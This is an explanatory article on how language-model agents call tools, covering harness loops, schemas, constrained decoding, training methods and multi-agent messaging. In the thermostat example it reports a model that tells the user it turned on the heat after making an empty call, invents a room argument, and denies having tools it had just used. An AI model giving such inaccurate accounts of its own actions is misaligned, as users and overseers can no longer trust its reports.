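# Tool use and function calling in language-model agents: how they produce agent-like behaviour, and how much competence lies behind it

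## The claim that tools turn a language model into an agent

Tool use, also called function calling, connects a language model to other software. A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it takes in at a given step, including earlier messages. On its own, the model can draft an email but cannot send it. With tool use, a program around the model scans its output for commands in an agreed format, runs them and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. Such systems search the web, edit files, send messages and complete long tasks, and their makers call them agents. People disagree about whether they deserve the name, partly because they mean different things by it.

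Arora (2025), in *What Makes Modern Day LLMs Agentic*, asked a small open model, Qwen3 0.6B, for the current temperature in Paris. A model's training data stops at some date, so it had nothing to answer from, and it replied that it had no access to live weather data. Arora then repeated the question with descriptions of two tools added to the context. A tool is a program outside the model that other software can run in response to the model's output, and these two returned a temperature and a wind speed. A tool's description, called its schema, gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. This time the model produced a tool call, a short piece of structured text that named the temperature tool and gave "Paris" and "celsius" as its arguments.

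At that point nothing had happened outside the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness, the software around the model, detects tool calls, runs them, returns the results and decides when to stop. Arora did this work with a few lines of code that added the tool result, the number 22, to the context and started the model again. The model then wrote that the current temperature in Paris was 22°C.

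The temperature tool in this demonstration was a dummy that returned 22 for every city. The schema asked for a location in the form "City, Country", but the model supplied only "Paris". Arora changed this to "Paris, France" when copying the call back into the context, and the model's next output described the amended call as the one it had made. A model's only record of what happened is the transcript that other software, or a programmer, gives it.

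One question about the weather takes two passes through the model. A longer task repeats the cycle many times, until the model produces output without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit. The full record of a run is called its trajectory. In engineering usage, an agent is a model and a harness working in a loop toward a task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), expresses this as the equation "agentic model = language model + harness".

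### A short history

The technique is about five years old. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions through a text-only web browser, using commands such as "search" and "quote" that it learned from about 6,000 recorded examples of people using the same browser. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a router that sends each request to the most suitable module, such as a calculator or a company database. Later that year, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations, with a few worked examples in the prompt and, in the main experiments, no further training. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the model itself to make calls, starting from a handful of demonstrations per tool. The technique became widely available to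 developers that June, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models trained to detect when a request needed a function and to write the call in the right format. Connecting each model to each data source still took custom work, and in November 2024 Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard to replace it. By March 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits 97 million times a month, according to Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation in *MCP is Growing Up*. A survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, reports that since about 2024 research has increasingly turned from imitating example calls to reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward.

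### Two forms of the claim

Many engineers hold that tools turn a language model into an agent. In *Tool Use / Function Calling*, the software engineer Addy Osmani writes that tools separate AI-assisted coding from agentic coding. Without them, a programmer copies and pastes between a chat window and an editor, whereas a system with tools works on the code directly. Osmani compares this to the difference between a brain in a jar and a person with hands. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after years of avoiding the word and collecting 211 definitions of it from readers. Not everyone uses this definition, and a few weeks later Willison complained about a press pack in which OpenAI defined an agent as a system that can do work independently on a user's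 behalf. OpenAI's definition does not mention tools, and a system that called tools constantly but waited for a person's approval at every step might well not meet it.

The deflationary form of the claim is that tool calling creates an illusion of agency. Arora argues that the model is predicting tokens that have the form of a call, not calling anything. It learned this pattern in training, just as it learned that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". The loop that generates the text is the same one Arora wrote out for GPT-2 in 2020, and only the training data and the format of the input have changed since.

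The same article also states that tool calling transforms a language model into an agent. The two statements are compatible if "agent" has the engineers' meaning in one and a richer meaning in the other, and much of the public argument about agents seems to involve the same difference in meaning. The point about prediction is also weaker than it first appears. Next-token prediction describes a call to the right tool and a call to the wrong one equally well, so it doesn't show whether a given system is good at using tools. Willison's formula doesn't show this either, because a model that makes one useless call after another in pursuit of a goal still satisfies it.

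### What the dispute runs together

The claim raises three separate questions: which part of the system acts, whether the system uses tools competently, and whether the whole system is an agent in some fuller sense than the one engineers use.

A reader of the software can largely tell who acts. The model writes the text of the call, and the harness executes it, either on the developer's machine or, for certain tools such as web search, on the model provider's servers. Often a person is involved too. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for example, requires its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes from usage data that the autonomy of a working agent is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The same model can therefore be part of a very independent system or a very dependent one.

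Competence and agency can each occur without the other. A router that reliably passes sums to a calculator is competent at that job, but few people would call it an agent. Some of the early systems that Yao and colleagues studied had the full loop of reasoning, action and observation, but kept repeating the same thought and action.

Willison uses "agent" as jargon but denies that these systems have agency in the fuller sense that people do, with goals and intentions of their own and the capacity to answer for what they do. Other definitions require much less, and philosophers have their own conditions. Showing that a system makes every tool call correctly would not settle which of these standards to use.

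### Competence and mimicry

Here, competence means tool use that stays correct when names, wording or results change, because it depends on the facts that make it correct. Mimicry looks like skilled tool use but fails when familiar cues are removed. The two can produce identical transcripts on a familiar task, so telling them apart requires changing the names, wording or results and testing again.

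How a model learned a skill does not settle whether it is competent or only mimicking. Nakano and colleagues call using a search engine something "a language model can mimic", and their model learned it by copying people. Yet in 56% of comparisons, human graders preferred its answers to those of the people it had copied. Nakano and colleagues would not expect copying alone to get past 50%. Part of the result is due to selection, since the system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest.

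An experiment by Karpas and colleagues shows that a model's tool use can stay accurate when questions change in one way and fail when they change in another. Their system used a language model only to extract the numbers and the operation from a question, and a calculator did the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from a wrong call. After training only on one-digit sums written in one format, the system made correct calls for all tested additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3, adding without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit sums right and 9% of five-digit ones. But when the team trained the system on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers written as words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"), accuracy fell to about 16%. Training on words and testing on digits gave 99%. These figures come from a small 2022 model and don't show how well current models handle arithmetic, but they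 do suggest that a claim of competence should specify which changes it covers.

ReAct became an early case of suspected mimicry. Yao and colleagues had reported that on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt. They attributed this to the interplay of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead traced the method's success to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand. Trivial changes to the examples, such as the use of synonyms, disrupted its performance. The high scores were real, but they were poor evidence that the interplay of reasoning and acting had produced them.

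### Four marks that can be tested

A competent system calls a tool when the task requires one, chooses it for its function rather than its familiar name, uses the result, and recovers when a call fails.

A model needs a tool to report today's weather but not to translate a paragraph, and Anthropic advises developers against providing tools for work the model can do from its training alone. A system can err by answering from outdated training data or by looking up information it already has. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that a developer can force the model to call a particular function or forbid calls altogether, so a well-timed call in a transcript is evidence of judgement only if the model was free not to make it.

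The choice of tool is harder to study than it sounds, because the model never receives the tool's code, only its schema and, later, its results. The model can therefore choose a tool by what it does only by following the description, and the obvious test is to keep the description and change the name. There is reason to expect this to have some effect. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for common jobs such as editing files and recommends them over a developer's own equivalents, because Claude has trained on thousands of successful trajectories with those exact schemas and so calls the tools more reliably. The company gives no numbers, and lower reliability with other schemas doesn't mean that Claude can't use them. People are also clumsier with unfamiliar tools. Still, results obtained with familiar tools may overstate how well a model will work with unfamiliar ones.

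The Paris demonstration barely shows whether a model uses what a tool returns, since copying one number was enough. Yao and colleagues offer better evidence from questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. They read through 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs for each of two methods, reasoning alone and reasoning with Wikipedia search. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without search and none with it, so the retrieved text was evidently shaping the answers. However, faulty reasoning made up 47% of failures with search, compared with 16% without it. Over the whole set of questions, the version with search did slightly worse, answering 27.4% correctly against 29.4%.

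In the same runs, 23% of the failures with search occurred when the search returned nothing useful and the model then had trouble rephrasing its query or finding another way forward. The model dated from 2022 and worked from a few examples in its prompt. According to Hu and colleagues, imitation taught recovery from errors poorly, and researchers have since tried to teach it with reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that Claude also recovers from errors more gracefully when it has trained on the schema, so familiarity can affect recovery as well as the choice of tool.

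Evidence on these questions comes from inspecting how the systems are built, mathematical proof, experiments that withhold or alter tools, measurements inside the model, observation of agents at work, and philosophical argument. No one kind is enough, because each leaves questions that another can address. For example, a harness's code shows what ran a tool call but not why the model wrote it, and an experiment can show that the model's behaviour depends on a cue only if the experimenters changed that cue.

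## How a tool call is written, executed and returned

Only one of the programs that handle a tool call is a language model. The rest are ordinary code that anyone with access can read, and anyone running the model on their own machine can also print the exact text that goes in and comes out. Following a single call from start to finish therefore shows much of what each program does.

### From schema to prompt

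Developers usually write a schema in JSON, a common notation for named fields and their values. A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so the schemas, the developer's instructions and the user's request must be combined into one text. OpenAI says its service inserts the schemas into the system message, the standing instructions near the start of the context, in a syntax its models were trained on. Schemas therefore take up context, and developers pay for them as input. Long lists of tools also make it harder for the model to choose between them, and OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20.

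A program called a template puts the text together and adds marker tokens, which show where each part begins and ends. *Tool Calling*, a documentation page from the French developer Mistral AI, gives an example with a calculator tool. The template writes the calculator's schema between markers that open and close the list of tools, then the question "What's 2+2?" between two markers of its own. Mistral AI gives security as one reason for using such tokens. Each marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary, and text that a user types does not turn into that number.

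Each model family has its own format. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog post that builds a small agent and prints the raw text at each stage, shows the same thermometer schema prepared for two models. Mistral's template leaves it as JSON. The template for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrites it as something like a function declaration, with the tool's description as a comment. The gpt-oss prompt ends with the opening of the model's turn, and the model continues from there.

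### Writing the call

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the sampler picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. In Mistral AI's example, the first token after the question is the marker that begins a tool call. The next tokens form a short piece of JSON that names the calculator and gives "2+2" as the operation. If the model had answered directly, its first token would have been ordinary text.

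In a format like this, the choice between calling a tool and answering directly depends on one token, and other software can influence that choice. Schick and colleagues could turn off tool use in Toolformer by setting the probability of the opening marker to zero. In their main tests, they made calls more frequent by starting one whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, not only when it was the most likely. Under this rule, Toolformer called its question-answering tool for 98.1% of the statements in a test of factual knowledge. Schick and colleagues write that the model decided this independently, but the rule must have caused some of those calls.

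Models trained to reason at length write out their reasoning before the call. In one gpt-oss transcript that Educated Guesswork published, the model compares a reading of 25 degrees with a threshold of 40, names the heating tool, and then begins the call. Models generate this reasoning one token at a time, like the rest of their output, and it is part of the context when they write the call.

### Checking, running and repeating

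The harness can recognise a call only if it knows the format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes a model whose calls the scoring software could not read. The software counted about 20% of the model's output as valid calls. It also gave the model a score of 97.5% on requests where the model should make no call, because it counted unreadable calls as no call. Verma left the model out of the comparison.

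Once it has recognised a call, the harness looks up the tool by name and runs the matching code. Some harnesses check the arguments first and some don't. The result goes back into the context as text. In Mistral AI's example it arrives between two markers for tool results, and newer versions of the format add an identifier that links each result to its call. The model then runs again and writes "2+2=4". The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

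```
context = instructions + tool schemas + user's request

repeat until the step limit:
    output  = model(context)
    context = context + output

    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop

    for each tool call in output:
        if the tool exists and the arguments pass the checks:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = error message
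        context = context + result
```

Commercial versions of the loop can end in more ways. Anthropic labels every response with the reason the model stopped, and the harness continues only while that reason is a tool call. The loop also ends if the output reaches its length limit or the model refuses the request, so an agent that has stopped may not have finished. For tools such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and limits the number of rounds. A developer who receives a paused response has to send the conversation back for the work to continue.

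The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next. Educated Guesswork demonstrates this with a chatbot that sends the model only the latest message. When the user wrote "My shirt is blue" and then asked what colour the shirt was, the model replied that it couldn't see what the user was wearing. When the program sent the whole conversation each time, the model answered correctly. A harness can also store information elsewhere and copy it back into the context later. OpenAI tells developers who use its reasoning models to return the earlier reasoning with each tool result, since the model would otherwise continue without it.

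Because the model receives only schemas and results, a harness can connect it to almost anything. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets a harness collect schemas from outside servers and forward calls to them. Educated Guesswork points out that the model needs no knowledge of the protocol, and that a new version with completely different syntax would require changes only to the harness. A schema can also represent another agent.

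### A thermostat without a thermometer

The agent in the Educated Guesswork post is a simple thermostat. It runs Mistral Small, a model with roughly 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The author chose this model because it runs on modest hardware. The agent has one tool that reads the temperature of a room and another that turns on the heat. Both schemas list the room as a required argument.

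The author first asked for the current temperature without mentioning a room, and the model wrote a call for the "living room". On some other runs it asked which room the author meant. The model generates every argument in a call, and this harness could not distinguish values the user had supplied from values the model had made up.

The tool returned 25, and the model reported a temperature of 25°C. Although the model invented the room, it picked a suitable tool and reported the result accurately. The answer was still baseless, because the tool was a dummy, like the one in the Paris demonstration, and returned 25 whatever its input. A model can't tell from a schema and a result alone whether a tool read a sensor or returned a constant, so the truth of the result depends on whoever wrote the tool.

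The next request was to check the living room and turn on the heat if the temperature was under 40 degrees. The model read the temperature, which was 25 degrees, and then called the heating tool with no arguments. The harness passed on the empty call, and the heating function, which ignored its input, returned "The heat is now on". The model then told the user that it had turned on the heat. The model should have specified the room, but its error went unnoticed because neither the harness nor the tool enforced the schema. In a house with a heater in every room, the same call would have failed or heated the wrong place. The model did correctly judge that 25 was below 40, which nothing in the harness could have done.

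The model got even this far only because the prompt told it explicitly to "use the right tool" for the heat. Without that phrase, it read the temperature, then wrote that it had no access to real-time data and couldn't control physical devices, and suggested placing a thermometer in the living room. In another version, the heating tool returned an empty result instead of a confirmation. The model called both tools and then wrote that it had no access to external tools. Both schemas were in the context throughout, and the harness would have run either tool again. A model generates statements about its own abilities the same way it generates other text, and they can contradict the tool calls recorded just above them.

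Educated Guesswork attributes these failures to the model's size and expects a stronger model to do better. The harness may also have contributed. In the context printed in the post, the user's message and the tool's result are labelled with their source, but the model's own call has no label. If the template dropped or garbled the unlabelled call, the model received a result with no sign that it had made a call, and its denials would be less surprising. The post doesn't test this. Its examples are also single runs, and the author warns that repeating them can give different results, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

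### Valid calls and correct calls

Software can prevent the empty heating call. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step, every token that would break a required format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool with a "passengers" field that must contain a whole number. Without the constraint, Claude might write the word "two", or the digit 2 inside quotation marks, which a program would treat as text. Suppose that a user wants two seats and that the call so far reads `{"passengers": `. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

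| Next token | Model's probability | Does the schema allow it? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (opens a piece of text) | 55% | No | 0% |
| `2` | 36% | Yes | 90% |
| `two` | 5% | No | 0% |
| `3` | 4% | Yes | 10% |

The sampler sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero, a step called masking, and scales up the others until they add up to 100% again. This rules out the token that had been most likely, which would have broken the booking program, and makes the right number the most likely choice. But the sampler could also have picked 3, and a booking for three people would have passed every check despite being wrong.

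The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) notes that an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not after `{"val`, where a field name is incomplete. OpenAI converts each schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, and uses it to work out which tokens are allowed after each new one. OpenAI's newest model at the time, trained on complicated schemas, scored 93% on the company's own test of following them, and 100% when disallowed tokens were masked.

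Masking guarantees only that a call is valid, meaning that it fits its schema. To be correct, the call must also name the right tool, with the right values, at a point where the task requires a call. Masking would have forced the thermostat's heating call to include a room, but it would still have allowed the invented "living room", because the schema accepts any text as a location.

The more calls fail because of their format, the more masking improves correctness. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents a program for masking, tested four Llama models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common benchmark. With masking, all their calls matched the schemas, and the rate of correct calls rose from 6% to 33% for the smallest model and from 46% to 86% for the largest. Verma used a later version of the benchmark and found much smaller effects. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid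 calls every time, so masking left both correct about 55% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, masking raised validity from 84.5% to 100% but correctness only from 52% to 57.5%.

Llama-3.1-8B produced valid calls 67% of the time without masking in *XGrammar-2*, but 100% of the time in Verma's test. Verma used only simple single-call items, which may explain some of the gap. Each figure applies to the model with a particular prompt, template and set of tasks.

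*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) gives examples of what masking can and cannot repair. Two small models had written the prices on a receipt as text. Masking made them write numbers, all of them correct. Another task called for a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, and masking did not change this because the schema accepted a list containing a single call. Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls and earned a perfect score, although the whole body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan tested five models on only 14 tasks, so the examples are more informative than the averages. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a similar division in a model that does not write strictly from left to right. Masking eliminated made-up function names, and the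 remaining errors were wrong choices among valid values.

Masking can also distort the choice of whether to call a tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted models to a list of real tool names plus a few special options such as "None". One 7-billion-parameter model then selected the right tool 78.1% of the time, up from 49.5%. On a different benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on a measure of reliability, probably because the restriction led it to name a tool when none was suitable. Masking can also prevent calls when a developer imposes a format on the final answer. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that the tags that open a tool call may not fit that format, in which case the model cannot write a call at all. Someone reading the trajectory might mistakenly attribute the missing call to the model's judgement rather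 than the sampler's settings.

### How models learn to call tools

The loop doesn't explain why a model writes a suitable call. Hu and colleagues divide the methods for getting it to do so into prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning, and expect working systems to combine them.

Prompting requires no training on tools. A developer describes the tools in ordinary language, perhaps adds some examples, and relies on what the model has already learned. *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, a post from Simplicity is SOTA on the history of these methods, mentions a program by Nat Friedman that listed a few browser commands in the prompt, such as clicking a link. The post attributes the success of prompting to models having already been trained on large amounts of code and trained to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues find prompting flexible but slow and brittle on long tasks.

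A model that learns to call tools by imitation needs recorded examples of good calls. People wrote the early examples by hand, which was expensive and limited the number of tools. For Toolformer, Schick and colleagues had a language model generate its own examples. The model read ordinary web text and proposed calls where they seemed likely to help. A program ran the proposed calls, and a filter kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict. They then trained the model on the same text with the remaining calls inserted.

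One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A proposed call just before "29%" divides 400 by 1400 and returns 0.29. The filter uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next. In slightly simplified notation, with *t* counting the tokens after the call and *z* standing for any extra text that the model receives beforehand, the rule is:

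```
L(z) = − Σ w(t) · log p(token t, given z and all earlier text)

L⁺   = L(call with its result)
L⁻   = the smaller of L(no call) and L(call without its result)

keep the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ
```

The weights *w*(*t*) shrink from one third for the first token to one fifteenth for the fifth and are zero after that, so a call has to help within those five tokens. The margin τ differs from tool to tool.

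Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "29" a probability of 2% without the call, 3% with the call but not its result, and 90% with both. With a weight of one third and natural logarithms, this token adds 1.30, 1.17 and 0.04 to the loss, respectively. If the next four tokens together add 0.30 in each case, the losses are 1.60, 1.47 and 0.34, so L⁻ is 1.47 and the improvement is 1.13. The filter keeps the call if the margin is 1.0 and discards it if the margin is 2.0. It would reject a call that added the two numbers at either margin, because the result, 1800, makes "29" no easier to predict.

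The comparison with a call that lacks its result is needed because the wording of a call can itself hint at what comes next, and a call should get credit only for information the tool supplied. The filter was strict in practice, and raising its margin from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

Toolformer's filter is now mainly of historical interest. It keeps calls that help to predict existing text, so it suits calculators and search engines but has no obvious way to assess a call that sends an email. The resulting model could also use only the five tools it was trained on. Later methods train models to use tools that first appear in the context. According to Simplicity is SOTA, the developers of NexusRaven, a 2023 model, started from a large collection of code and had a language model write descriptions of the functions and requests that would need them. They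 then added similar functions to each example so that the model had to learn to tell them apart. Meta described a comparable procedure for Llama 3. The developers of a more recent series, xLAM 2, generated entire fictional conversations with many calls and used language models to check them. The largest developers disclose much less, and Simplicity is SOTA found that many of their papers give no details.

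In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, with real or simulated tools, instead of copying recorded calls. Examples cited by Hu and colleagues include ReTool, which used rewards to teach models to distinguish problems that need a tool from those they can solve without one, and Search-R1, which produced more effective searching than imitation alone. However, when the reward depends on the final outcome, training can reinforce everything the model did in a successful attempt, including needless calls and harmless sloppiness.

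The largest developers now train models to use some specific tools, so Educated Guesswork's statement that developers train models only to use tools in general is no longer accurate for them. Anthropic has trained Claude on particular schemas for common jobs, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use its own file-editing tool. Such training may make models worse at using other developers' tools.

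### Invented fields in newer Claude models

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a possible example of that drawback. Pi, a coding harness that competes with Claude Code, has an edit tool that accepts a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. In July 2026 Ronacher reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that were not in the schema, such as "requireUnique", "matchCase" and "cost", while older Claude models did not. In the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were exactly right, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields and prompted the model to try again.

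The fault depended heavily on the context. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it, and Ronacher needed transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, to reproduce it. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, though this was a difficult session and the figure is not a general error rate. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context halved the failures. Strict mode, Anthropic's version of constrained decoding, eliminated them in his runs.

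Ronacher suspects that training is the cause, though he had no access to Anthropic's training process. He read Claude Code's compressed code and found that it accepts alternative field names, repairs broken characters and silently removes fields it doesn't recognise. If Claude trained in a harness like this, a call with a stray field would still have edited the file and been rewarded, so training would have done little to stop the model adding such fields. Claude Code's own edit tool takes one old text, one new text and an optional flag, and Ronacher guesses that the newer models have learned to include an optional field at the end of an edit. Pi's schema has no such field, so the models produce a different plausible name each time.

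Several details fit this account. Only the newer models showed the fault, the invented names varied, and they appeared where the model had just finished a long piece of text and had to either close the entry or begin another field. The success of strict mode is weaker support, because masking removes extra fields whatever their cause. A proper test would train the same model once in a strict harness and once in a forgiving one, which is hard for anyone outside a large developer. People make similar mistakes. An example in Mistral AI's documentation gives the calculator an additional argument, "format", with the value "celsius", presumably left over from a weather page.

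In Ronacher's case, Pi rejected edits whose substance was right, whereas the thermostat's harness accepted a call with nothing in it. Whether a call succeeds therefore depends on the harness's tolerance as well as the model's accuracy. Ronacher had been sceptical of strict mode because masking can reduce the quality of a model's output, and there is some evidence for this. Verma found that forcing answers to school mathematics problems into JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points, but Qwen3-8B's by only about one. After the episode with Pi, Ronacher concluded that harnesses need stronger guarantees somewhere.

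### Who acts and who chooses

The harness executes the tool calls, but the model chooses which tool to call, which arguments to supply and when to stop, within the limits that the developer and the sampler set.

All of these choices come from next-token prediction, yet models differ widely in how well they choose. Verma gave three models requests that none of the available functions suited. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79% and Mistral-7B in 46%. On requests that did need a call, Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate. The difference must lie in what each model's predictions depend on, which can't be learned from a harness's code.

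## How agents pass messages through tool calls, and whether groups do better

A tool named "research" may query a search engine, or it may start a second agent with its own model, instructions and tools. Developers can build groups of agents this way, using harnesses that turn tool calls into messages.

### Four ways to connect agents

The simplest arrangement wraps one agent as a tool for another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a research assistant with a tool named "summarize_text". When the assistant's model writes a call to this tool, the harness starts a separate loop for a summarising agent and gives it the text from the call. The summary comes back as the tool result, and the calling agent keeps control of the conversation and writes the reply to the user. An agent that another agent starts or calls in this way is a sub-agent, and it can have its own tools. In Addy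 Osmani's *Lesson 3*, a trip planner calls separate agents for flights, hotels and activities, and needs no information about how they search.

A handoff transfers the conversation to another agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that each handoff appears to the model as a tool, so an agent that can pass customers to a refund agent has a tool named "transfer_to_refund_agent". If the model calls it, the harness stops running the first agent and continues with the refund agent's instructions and tools. By default the new agent receives the whole conversation, but a developer can filter it, for example to remove earlier tool calls. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, the typical use is a router that classifies a request and passes it to a specialist, which then deals with the user directly.

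Frameworks differ in what they pass between agents. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, also gives the receiving agent the message history, but removes the system messages. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that instructions written for one agent easily confuse another, especially if they mention tools that the other agent lacks. When the receiving agent finishes, Inspect adds that agent's messages to the shared history.

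An agent that calls a send-message tool can keep working without waiting for a reply, and it may never get one. The call includes a recipient and some text. The harness stores the text, returns a short confirmation to the sender and adds the message to the recipient's context before the recipient's next pass.

Agents can also communicate through a shared file or task list, which they read and change with ordinary file tools. An agent sees another agent's entry only when it opens the file. With a task list, the harness also has to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

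All of this works within one developer's system. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents that belong to different organisations. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent's harness reads the card and sends a message, and the remote agent can answer at once or open a task. A task has a status, such as working, waiting for input or completed, so it can run for hours and the remote agent can ask a question before it finishes. A typical call through the Model Context Protocol has fixed arguments and gets a single result. The two protocols can overlap, because a developer can put an agent behind a Model Context Protocol server, and a harness can present a remote agent to its own model as another tool.

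### One exchange in full

Suppose that a user asks agent A to find a room in Leeds for a meeting of 40 people on 12 June. The budget is £500, and one guest uses a wheelchair. Agent A has a tool named "research", and when it calls this tool, the harness runs agent B. The exchange might go as follows.

| Step | What enters A's context | What enters B's context |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The whole request, with the budget and the wheelchair | Nothing, because B is not yet running |
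| A calls "research" | The call, with the argument "Find meeting rooms in Leeds for 40 people, free on 12 June, under £500" | B's own instructions, the schema of its search tool, and A's sentence as the request |
| B searches | Nothing | Six search calls and their results, including a page which mentions that Canal Hall is up a flight of stairs |
| B finishes | A tool result: "Canal Hall (£450) and the Mill Room (£480) are both free on 12 June" | The same sentence, as B's final output |
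| A answers the user | A recommendation of Canal Hall, because it is cheaper | Nothing, because B's run is over |

The recommendation is wrong, although both agents wrote valid calls and B correctly answered the request it received. A's call left out the wheelchair, so B had no reason to report the stairs. The two facts that together ruled out Canal Hall were never in the same context. A also could not tell from the result whether B had checked anything, as with the dummy thermometer.

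A could have copied the user's whole request into the call, so the channel did not force this outcome. Anthropic found that its models needed help writing good briefs. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an early version in which the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that every brief included an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

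A's model receives B's report in the same form as a number from a calculator. The schema may describe B as an expert colleague, and A may write that "my colleague has found two rooms", but it could write the same sentence if the tool were a fixed program that always returned those two names. Language that sounds like teamwork is therefore poor evidence that agents are helping each other. Handoffs can resemble teamwork even less. If both agents run on the same model, the harness replaces only the instructions and the list of tools, and the same network continues the conversation.

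Agents could still collaborate even if they message each other through the same kind of tool call they use for a calculator. People also work together by exchanging text, and a message from another agent can contain information that no calculator could supply. To find out whether the exchange helps, researchers need experiments that compare groups with single agents or that change the messages.

### What a message loses and costs

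Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a group. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* the full context and *M* a message that one agent writes from that context for another. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives:

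```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

lowest possible error rate from C  ≤  lowest possible error rate from M
```

The second line has a short proof. An agent with the full context can write the message itself and do whatever the recipient would have done, so it can match any error rate the recipient achieves and may be able to improve on it.

The proof assumes a reader that uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook or misread things in long and noisy texts, so a good summary can be more useful to them than the original. The inequality also compares a message only with the context from which it was written. In the Leeds example, B found pages that A never had, so A's context could not replace B's report. The pair should be compared with a single agent that ran the six searches itself. That agent would have had the wheelchair and the stairs in one context and could in principle do at least as well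 as the pair. Only testing can show whether a real model would still connect the two facts after a hundred searches.

Messages also use tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it. Suppose four agents work in a chain, with three messages between them. If each agent uses 2,000 tokens for its own work and each message is 500 tokens long, the chain uses 4 × 2,000 + 3 × 2 × 500 = 11,000 tokens, of which 3,000 are for communication. Context length also limits how many reports one agent can take in. A context of 200,000 tokens has room for at most 40 reports of 5,000 tokens each, before counting the agent's own instructions.

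A fair test therefore gives a single agent and a group the same total budget. Few developers' claims about groups meet that standard.

### Anthropic's research system

One of the best-known claims that groups do better comes from Anthropic, which described its research system in June 2025. A lead agent plans the research and uses tools to create sub-agents, typically three to five at a time. They search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent then either writes an answer or creates more sub-agents. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the group outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

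The group also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and groups about 15 times as many. A group therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, although these figures are averages over everyday use and don't come from the test. On BrowseComp, a public benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that groups work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem."

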